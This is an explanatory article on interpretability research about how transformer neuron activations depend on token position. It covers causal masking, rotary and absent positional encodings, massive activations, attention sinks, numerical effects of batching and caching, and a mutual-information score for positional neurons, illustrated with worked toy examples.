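# How Neuron Activations in Transformer Language Models Depend on Token Position

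## What activations, positions and persistence mean in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To do this, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers record them to find out what the network responds to. Some activations depend on what the text says, some on the token's position in the input, and some on both. The first token is unusual because in many models a few of its activations grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens and stay that large through most of the network. Papers use both "activation" and "persistent" in several senses, so it is hard to tell whether such lasting activity reflects meaning or only position without knowing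 which number the researchers measured.

### One sentence on its way through the model

Suppose the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the input "The river froze overnight" into its four words. Their positions run from 1 to 4. Some papers count from 0, but the first position is the place of the first token under either count. The model looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Each vector contains $d$ numbers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained for *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), $d$ is 2,048.

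Each looked-up vector is the start of a residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for one token and to which every later block adds its output. A decoder model, the kind that predicts text from left to right, stacks some dozens of layers, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the arithmetic for the Llama family of models. For a single token it comes to

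$$h_t^{(i+1)} = h_t^{(i)} + F_i\big(\tilde h_1^{(i)}, \dots, \tilde h_t^{(i)}\big), \qquad \tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h_t^{(i)}$ is the residual stream of token $t$ entering block $i$, $F_i$ is the function the block computes, and the tilde marks normalisation with RMSNorm. Normalisation gives every vector the same length before a block uses it, so the block's output depends on how large each value is relative to the token's other values. The index $i$ counts blocks, two to a layer, so block 4 is the feed-forward half of layer 2. Other papers may number them differently.

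Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block removes it. GPT-2, OPT and the Llama models use this plain addition, but some recent models do not. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 weights the contributions of different layers with attention scores, and DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path.

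An attention block contains several heads, which work side by side. Each head multiplies the normalised vector of every token by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q \tilde h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K \tilde h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V \tilde h_t$, and then computes

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\big(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} \exp\big(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

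where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product scores how well the query of token $t$ matches the key of token $s$. The softmax function, on the left, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values. A further matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to length $d$, and the block adds the contributions of all its heads to the residual stream.

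The sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For "froze", a head spreads its weight over "The", "river" and "froze", and gives no weight to "overnight". The first token, "The", can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head of every layer. In a standard model, only attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. During text generation, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it can add a token without recomputing the earlier ones.

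The feed-forward block (papers also write "MLP") treats each token separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the plain version as

$$\mathrm{FF}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} \tilde h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth function that is near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to one neuron. Neuron $j$ computes one number per token, $\sigma(w_j \cdot \tilde h_t + b_j)$, and the block multiplies column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

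Most current open models use a gated version, SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} \tilde h) \odot W_{\text{up}} \tilde h\big)$$

SiLU is a curve much like GELU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared gated and plain layers at equal parameter count and found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with a plain ReLU layer to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. A neuron in such a layer is still one hidden unit with one value per token, but that value is now a product of two terms and can be large with either sign. A rule such as "active means above zero", which works tolerably for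 GPT-2, therefore does not carry over directly.

### Neurons, channels and features

Papers use the word "activation" for the values of all three things in this table. The counts are for the 1.3-billion-parameter design above.

| Term | What it is | How many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | One hidden unit of one feed-forward layer | 8,192 in each layer, separate for every layer |
| Channel | One coordinate of the residual stream | 2,048, the same ones at every depth |
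| Sparse autoencoder feature | A direction in activation space | As many as the researcher chooses |

The most common confusion is between a neuron and a channel. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues use "activation" for a single value in the residual stream and "feature dimension" for a channel. Gurnee and colleagues use "activation" for the output of a neuron. The huge values that Sun, Chen and colleagues report in dimension 1415 of LLaMA2-7B are therefore unrelated to neuron 1415 of any layer.

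In theory, single channels of the residual stream should mean little on their own. Blocks read from the stream and add to it through learned matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and have the same model in different coordinates. The same is not possible for neurons, because the function $\sigma$ acts on each of them individually. Yet trained models put extreme values into particular channels of the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They ruled out one kind of normalisation, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

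A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which may span many neurons or channels. The feature's value measures how strongly that direction is present at a given token.

### How the model knows where a token stands

The attention formula depends on token position only through the mask. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, without the mask, shuffling the input tokens just shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore usually supply position explicitly, with a positional encoding.

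GPT-2 and OPT use learned position vectors, stored in a second table with one vector $p_t$ per position up to a fixed maximum. The residual stream starts as $h_t^{(1)} = e(x_t) + p_t$, the sum of the token's embedding and the position's vector, so a neuron in the first layer can respond to position directly. Gurnee and colleagues show examples of such positional neurons, whose activity depends mainly on the token's position.

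Llama and Qwen use rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). It adds nothing to the residual stream. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $r$ at position $t$ by the angle $t\theta_r$, where $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d_{\text{head}}}$ and $r$ starts from 0. With eight coordinates the four speeds are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so by position 100 the fastest pair has turned through 100 radians and the slowest through a tenth of one. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel:

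$$(R_t q_t) \cdot (R_s k_s) = q_t^{\top} R_{s-t}\, k_s$$

Rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys inside attention, so position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them. Values usually stay unrotated. Because no position information is added to the token embeddings, the word "river" enters the first block with the same vector at position 2 as at position 2,000. If a neuron further up responds to absolute position, attention must have supplied the information.

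Attention can do so even without positional encoding. Haviv and colleagues trained models without it and compared them with otherwise identical models that had it. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely candidates the model is choosing among) was 13.10 without encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to guess a token's position from its residual stream. In the model without encoding, the probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network they did about as well as on the model with learned vectors. The position information probably comes from the causal mask, which lets a token attend to more predecessors the later it appears in the text. Haviv and colleagues present this as a conjecture, though a good control experiment supports it. Models with no mask, which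 fill in blanks using text on both sides, had a perplexity of 147 without positional encoding, compared with about 4 with it.

Kimi K3, according to Raschka, has no positional encoding in any layer. Many recent models combine global attention layers that lack an encoding with local layers, such as sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how position gets into these hybrids. If the window is 64 tokens wide and the weights are roughly even, two adjacent tokens average over 63 tokens in common, and the overlap shrinks steadily to zero at distance 64. Nearby residual streams therefore resemble each other, and later layers can use the resemblance as a measure of distance. The resemblance reveals little about absolute position, and earlier probing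 work cited in the paper could not recover absolute position from hybrids of this type. Findings about positional neurons in GPT-2 may well not apply to these hybrids.

Some models place a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token before every text. The first position then always holds the same token, and because of the causal mask, its residual stream does not depend on anything that follows, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Its activations are therefore the same for every text, so a researcher cannot tell from them whether the position or the identity of the token is responsible. A model with a BOS token in its vocabulary may not have always seen that token first in training. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2's developers inserted the BOS token before cutting the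 training text into chunks, so the token in first position was mostly random.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are extreme values that appear in a few channels of the residual stream at a few tokens, most reliably at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term, count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that depth.

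An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term, attribute attention sinks to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token matches the query. They argue that the excess weight tends to go to the first tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

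Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, but a massive activation is a value in the residual stream, while an attention sink is a pattern in attention weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to a model's design can suppress either one without the other. Neither is a neuron, although massive activations come mostly from feed-forward neurons in an early layer.

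### Three kinds of persistence

A value can persist across layers at one token. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations that appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a value already there persists unless a later block cancels it. Because every layer has its own neurons, only a neuron's contribution to the residual stream can persist this way, not the neuron itself.

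A neuron can also stay active from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues show one in a GPT-2 model that is active in medical text, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, and not elsewhere. The feed-forward block computes the neuron afresh at each token, so the neuron stays active only if each token's residual stream contains whatever it responds to. For a context neuron like this one, attention has to carry information about the topic to tokens such as "the" that do not reveal it. A positional neuron can be just as steady over a stretch of text because the positions in that stretch are close together.

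Finally, an early token can keep influencing later ones through its keys and values, which the model computes once and reuses. Xiao and colleagues tested how much this can matter by limiting Llama-2-13B's cache to 1,024 tokens of a long book. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, but 5,158 when it held only the most recent 1,024. No neuron needs to stay active for this to happen, and an early token's activations, keys and values don't change after the model has processed it.

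Whether meaning or position matters can vary from case to case. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, whatever word it is, which suggests that position matters. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first full stop or line break, where the token's identity plainly matters. The medical neuron responds to content. In "The river froze overnight", the same attention heads may let the last word draw on "The" because it comes first and on "river" because of its meaning.

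## What the architecture implies about parallel and token-by-token processing

A transformer can process a text in two ways. In a parallel pass, it computes each layer for all tokens together. In a cached pass, it processes one token at a time and reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Researchers usually record activations during parallel passes, while chatbots write their replies with cached ones. In exact arithmetic, the causal mask ensures that every neuron has the same value either way.

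### The same activations by either route

When token $t$ enters the first layer, its residual stream depends only on that token and, in models such as GPT-2, on its position. Attention adds information only from tokens 1 to $t$, and the feed-forward block adds none from other tokens, so layer 1's output at token $t$ doesn't depend on later tokens. The same is true of every later layer, because each one combines only the previous layer's outputs at tokens 1 to $t$.

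A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose the residual stream is a single number, attention spreads its weight evenly, each token's value is simply its stream, and there is no normalisation. Each layer has one neuron, which computes $\max(0, h-4)$ from the stream $h$ and adds the result to it. For "The river froze", with made-up embeddings, this gives:

| | The | river | froze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
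| Embedding | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Attention output, layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stream after attention | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Neuron, layer 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Stream after layer 1 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Attention output, layer 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

A parallel pass fills in the table row by row, and a cached pass fills it in column by column. To fill in the "froze" column, the cached pass needs only the layer 1 values 1 and 5 and the layer 2 values 2 and 12 from the other two columns, which are exactly the values the cache holds. If the text continued with "flooded" instead of "froze", only the last column would change. Without the mask, all three tokens would average over the whole text and get 4 as their first attention output, so each new word would change every column and the model would have to recompute them all.

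Real models have thousands of channels and uneven attention weights, but each column still depends only on itself and the columns to its left. All positions also share the same parameters, as the equations in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) show.

Activations recorded on the first 100 tokens of a document are therefore valid however the document continues, and no neuron can respond directly to the number of tokens still to come. If a neuron's activity seems to follow the distance to the end of the text, either the text contains clues to its length or the researcher used texts of equal length, so that a token's position determines its distance from the end.

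### Rounding, batches and chunks

Parallel and cached passes add up the same terms, but not always in the same order. The order can change the result because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached generation with generation that recomputes the whole text for each new token. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 600 maths problems each. The two methods disagreed on about 1% of tokens in float16, a 16-bit format, and never disagreed in 32-bit arithmetic. In the paper's main experiment, however, the two methods produced different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. The average divergence between their predictions was above 10,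 compared with about 0.11 in the 600-problem test, for the same models in the same format. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the larger divergence, since Chodavarapu and Xu measured a rounding error of only 0.036% in a single sum. Some other difference between the two programs seems more likely.

Servers usually process several users' texts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can also affect activations. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that batch sizes vary with demand and that GPU programs split up their sums differently for different sizes, so the same text can get slightly different activations from one run to the next. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from variation between runs with identical batches, which has a different cause and is uncommon in current systems.

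In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the residual stream at the last prompt token by 1.3% of its length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, which has three more binary digits of precision, the change was about an eighth as large for Llama and Qwen. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of these two models' vectors matched exactly. The differences hardly grew from layer to layer. An error of 1% is negligible beside a massive activation a thousand times the median, but it could matter for a neuron close to its threshold.

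Rounding has larger consequences during generation, because a small change can determine which of two nearly equal candidates becomes the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.005 in bfloat16 and 0.0006 in float16. Khatri found that changing the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of bfloat16 runs, and that by the twentieth token 25% of the paired runs had different tokens. Once two runs diverge, comparing their activations means comparing different texts. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same finished text through the model under both conditions.

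Large activations can also exceed the range of a number format. The largest number float16 can represent is 65,504. Khatri found that activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded this limit, which made every recorded vector from the middle of the network onward invalid.

In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, activations can also differ for a reason other than rounding. *DiFR* (2025) notes that each network has limited capacity, so the choice of networks for one token can depend on other texts in the batch. A neuron may therefore run for a token in one batch but not in another.

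Truncating the cache also changes the calculation, since it removes terms from the attention sums. But it does not create a new first token, because the remaining tokens keep the keys and values that the model computed while the deleted tokens were still present.

Feeding in a text as separate chunks does create new first tokens. If the toy model receives "froze" by itself, its first attention output is 6 instead of 4, and its neuron has the value 8 instead of 6. If a researcher cuts a book into chunks of 1,024 tokens, a neuron that responds to the first position will be active every 1,024 tokens, at places in the book that have nothing in common except that they start a chunk.

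In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) fed four models a ten-word window that moved through a text one word at a time, so that each word they analysed appeared once at every position. They estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction in each layer. The profiles were almost the same for eight different texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that the importance of a position, averaged over many words, hardly depends on content, but Rahimi and colleagues did not measure individual neurons.

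Some models, such as Transformer-XL, carry information over from one chunk to the next, so a chunk's first token can still attend to something earlier. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transformer-XL's attention sinks are at punctuation and other special tokens rather than at the first token, and attributes this to the model's training.

### A neuron has no memory of its own

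In a recurrent network, the older design for processing text, a unit's value at one token is an input to its value at the next. In simple form,

$$n_t = f(W x_t + U n_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $U$ holds the weights from the previous state. A unit with a strong positive weight to itself can switch on at one word and stay on long after it. The formula for a transformer neuron has no term for its own earlier value. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) likewise describes transformers as having no recurrence.

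A neuron can still affect later tokens, but only when attention in a higher layer carries its output to them. Information therefore has to move up at least one layer each time it moves to a later token, so a neuron in layer 10 cannot affect any layer 10 neuron at a later token, including the same neuron.

In the toy model, if a researcher sets the layer 1 neuron to zero at "river", the same neuron at "froze" still has the value 6. The change reaches "froze" only in layer 2, where the attention output falls from 10 to about 8.7. In a recurrent network, a similar intervention could change the same unit at every later word.

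A neuron therefore stays active through a passage because of what each token's residual stream contains. This could be information about the topic or about the token's position, and a plot of the neuron's activations across tokens does not show which.

The key-value cache is a kind of memory that gains one entry per token in every layer and never changes old entries, whereas a recurrent network keeps overwriting a state of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes some recent models that do include layers with a recurrent state. In a 32-layer transformer, information can move from token to token at most 32 times in one forward pass, once per layer, while a recurrent network passes its state on 1,000 times in 1,000 tokens. During generation, the model's chosen token becomes its next input, so a neuron in the last layer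 can also affect one in the first by changing which token is chosen.

### Why positions differ when they share the same weights

If every position uses the same weights, it is not obvious why the first token should behave differently from the rest. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) argues by elimination that the difference must come from attention, because feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual additions work identically at every position. The argument holds for models such as Llama 2, but in GPT-2 the learned position vectors are a second possible source.

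Since the first token gives itself an attention weight of 1, the output of each head is that token's own value. Adding up the heads gives

$$\text{output}_1 = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V \tilde h_1$$

which is a linear map of the token's own normalised vector. Queries, keys and rotary encoding make no difference here, because a softmax over a single score is always 1. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) calls this state "value-non-mixing" and argues that it contributes to attention sinks and massive activations whatever the first token is.

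At the first position, therefore, each layer's result depends only on the result of the layer before. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) checked this in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* using eight prompts that all began with the BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the first position's residual stream was identical across prompts at every layer they measured, while the second position's varied with the second token.

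All later tokens receive averages, and averages of vectors that point in different directions are shorter than the vectors themselves. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles, for example, have an average of length 0.71. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, turned this into a formula. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own:

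$$v_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\; s_i$$

The unit vector $u$ is the shared direction, $a$ measures how strongly the values point along it, and each $s_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $u$ and independent of the others. The dot product of a value with itself is 1. For two different tokens, the random parts cancel on average, so the expected dot product of their values is $a^2$.

If the attention weights are $p_1, \dots, p_t$, the output is $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$, and its expected squared length is

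$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + a^2 \sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j$$

Because the weights sum to 1, the products $p_i p_j$ over all pairs, including $i = j$, also sum to 1. The second sum is therefore $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position the sum of squared weights is 1, so the expected squared length is 1 whatever $a$ is. If attention is spread evenly over $t$ tokens, the sum is $1/t$. For $a = 0.5$, the squared length is $0.25 + 0.75/t$, so the length is about 1 at position 1, 0.66 at position 4 and 0.51 at position 64. The length never falls below 0.5, the length of the shared part, however long the text is.

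Peng and colleagues also measured the length of the first layer's attention output in three Llama models, without a BOS token. The table compares their measurements with the formula's values for $a = 0.5$ and even attention, counting the first position as 1.

| Position | Formula | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
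| 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 17 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 65 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

The lengths fall in all three models, as the formula predicts, but at first they fall more slowly than it predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, an $a$ of about 0.67 matches the total drop. With that value, and scaled to start at 0.87, the formula predicts 0.74 at the second position, where the measured length is 0.82. Uneven attention would explain the gap, because a token that gives most of its weight to one other token, or to itself, does little averaging. For the same reason, a later token with very concentrated attention can resemble a first token.

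The decline occurs even without meaningful text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports a similar decline in Llama-2-7B on random inputs, where the variance of the first layer's attention output was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply. The tokens must differ, however, because the average of identical values is the same value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's attention output is only 6% longer than the second's. Averaging can distinguish the first position, but later blocks must amplify the difference enormously to produce a massive activation.

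### What the causal mask reveals about position

The same averaging provides information about all positions, not only the first, and could be how the models that Haviv and colleagues trained without positional encoding count preceding tokens. Probes could recover position within four layers, more accurately near the start of the text. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given token, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using word order.

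*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that such counting is possible. If a head spreads its attention evenly, and its value is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for every other token, its output at position $t$ is $1/t$, which the feed-forward block can convert into $t$. Later layers can then use the positions to make attention depend on distance. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The trained models' attention patterns looked most like those of models with a relative encoding, which represents distances between tokens.

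The signal $1/t$ also fades quickly, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out. It changes by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3, but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.001 are almost eight times as far apart as those last two values, so a single number in this format could not distinguish the two later positions.

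Even an untrained model carries position information. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) studied a model with random weights, random input vectors and no positional encoding. They proved that the variance of the first layer's attention output at position $t$ is proportional to $1/t$ if the initial weights are small enough to make attention nearly even. This matches the formula of Peng and colleagues with $a = 0$. Probes on the untrained model predicted position better than chance, and their accuracy improved as the model had more layers. Without the causal mask, every token would average over the whole text, and the variance would be the same at every position. In a trained model, Chi and colleagues found the predicted decline in the lowest layer, but higher layers departed from it.

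Variance may not be the main signal after training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked instead at the similarity between nearby tokens' vectors, which arises with full attention much as it does with a sliding window. If attention is uniform and the values are unrelated, the cosine similarity of the outputs at positions $s < t$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$. That is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, but 0.25 for positions 4 and 64. Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. In small models for tasks such as reversing a string of digits, this was about half the time for the embeddings, as expected by chance, at least 80% of the time after one layer, and above 75% in all later layers. Vector length was a much less reliable guide to position in the trained models,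 and in one example it increased with position in the last layer.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Behind RoPE* that the mask also affects attention scores. In a model without learned weights, feed-forward blocks or positional encoding, each token's scores in the second layer are higher for nearer tokens. The first token gets the lowest score, so the mask does not produce an attention sink in this simplified model. Kim and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without positional encoding and found a similar but much stronger pattern, which they attribute to the learned weights.

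Over several layers, the mask can instead favour early tokens. Suppose attention is even and there is no residual stream. After one layer, "froze" draws a third of its content from each of "The", "river" and itself. After two layers, the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because "river" already consists half of "The". *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested what models learn from this by training them on data in which either the beginning or the end of the sequence was especially important. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the models learned to favour the beginning but not the end. Models that computed exact positions should have been able to learn both. The mask may therefore give trained models a bias towards early tokens rather than the full count of positions that the existence proof allows.

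Models with rotary encoding also have a causal mask, so their attention does not depend on distance alone. If all attention scores are equal, a token at position 2 gives the token before it a weight of 1/2, while a token at position 100 gives the token before it a weight of 1/100. Kim and colleagues found that the mask distorts the relative pattern of rotary encoding in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

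Ruscio and colleagues estimated the size of such effects by measuring how much better absolute position and distance together predict attention scores than distance alone. Averaged over all heads, the improvement was under 2% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but for the first five positions it was between 25% and 31%. Removing the mask reduced the figure for these positions by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral, though Mistral's reduction over all positions was 88%. These reductions are only a rough estimate of the mask's share of the effect, because the models had never run without a mask in training. The effect does not seem to depend on meaning, since in Llama it was about as large for random tokens as for natural text.

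## Surveys of which neurons respond to position

The causal mask and the positional encoding both give neurons access to position, but researchers have to record activations to find out how many neurons respond to it. Later studies followed the survey in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which covers OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT is convenient to survey because its neurons use ReLU, which turns every negative input into exactly zero, so researchers can tell whether a neuron is on or off at a given token without choosing a cut-off.

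Voita and colleagues came across positional neurons by accident while counting dead neurons, which stayed inactive throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text. They noticed that some other neurons were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. They then looked for position dependence in general, using inputs of exactly 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of maths problems and a collection of computer code.

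### Scoring a neuron

For each neuron, Voita and colleagues measured how often it was active at each position and compared these frequencies with its overall frequency. Their score is the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the share of inputs in which the neuron is active at position $t$, $f$ is the average of $f_t$ over all positions, and $T$ is 2,048. Each position has weight $1/T$ because every input is $T$ tokens long. A neuron that is equally active at every position scores 0. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues classed a neuron as positional if its score exceeded 0.05.

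A neuron might be active at every position in the first half of the input and at none in the second, so that $f = 0.5$. In the first half $f_t = 1$, so the first term is $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$ and the second is zero. In the second half $f_t = 0$, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.69. The average is 0.69, which is the maximum because position completely determines whether the neuron is active.

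Now take a neuron that is active 10% of the time in the first half and 20% in the second, so that $f = 0.15$. The bracket comes to

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.15} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.85} \approx 0.011$$

in the first half and about 0.009 in the second, for a score of 0.01. The neuron falls short of the threshold even though it is twice as active in the second half, because position does little to predict whether it is active at any particular token.

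Some further cases show what the threshold lets through and what it misses:

| Neuron | Score in nats | Above 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always on in the first half, always off in the second | 0.693 | Yes |
| On 34% of the time in the first half, 66% in the second | 0.052 | Yes |
| On 10% of the time in the first half, 20% in the second | 0.010 | No |
| On only at the first 18 positions | 0.050 | Just |
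| On only at the first 17 positions | 0.048 | No |
| On only at the first position | 0.004 | No |

The neuron in the second row passes the threshold, but knowing the position removes less than 8% of the uncertainty about whether it is active. Something else, probably the text, accounts for the rest. Voita and colleagues describe the neurons they selected as depending on position rather than content, which is accurate for neurons with high scores but too strong for those near the threshold.

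The last two rows show a more serious problem. A neuron that is active at the first position of every input and nowhere else depends entirely on position (unless it is responding to a BOS token), yet its score is less than a tenth of the threshold because the first position is only one of the 2,048 being averaged. Some of the neurons that prompted the search may therefore have failed the test. More generally, a neuron that is active on fewer than about 0.9% of tokens cannot reach 0.05, whatever it responds to.

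Chance is not a serious concern, because even with only 100 inputs, random variation would give a neuron that doesn't respond to position an average score of at most about 0.005. More inputs would reduce this.

### Four patterns of activity

Voita and colleagues plotted each selected neuron's frequency against position and sorted the plots into four groups:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases.
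- Some neurons reach both extremes without oscillating: they are always active in one range of positions and never active in another. Usually there is a single boundary, with the neuron on before it and off after it, or the reverse.
- Others reach only one extreme. Such a neuron might never be active beyond some position, but before it be active in some texts and not in others.
- The remaining neurons vary strongly with position but have no range in which they are always on or always off. They typically have the lowest scores.

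The first three groups each have a strong version, in which the frequency is exactly 0 or 1 over the relevant ranges, and a weak version, in which it is only close to 0 or 1.

The clearest case is the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, which has ten strongly oscillatory neurons. Their active ranges look alike, except that each is shifted relative to the others. The shifts are in regular order, so together the neurons cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant.

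A made-up example with three neurons shows why shifted copies are useful. Suppose each neuron is on for six positions and then off for six, with neuron A turning on at position 1, B at position 3 and C at position 5.

| Positions | Neurons that are on |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | A |
| 3–4 | A, B |
| 5–6 | A, B, C |
| 7–8 | B, C |
| 9–10 | C |
| 11–12 | None |

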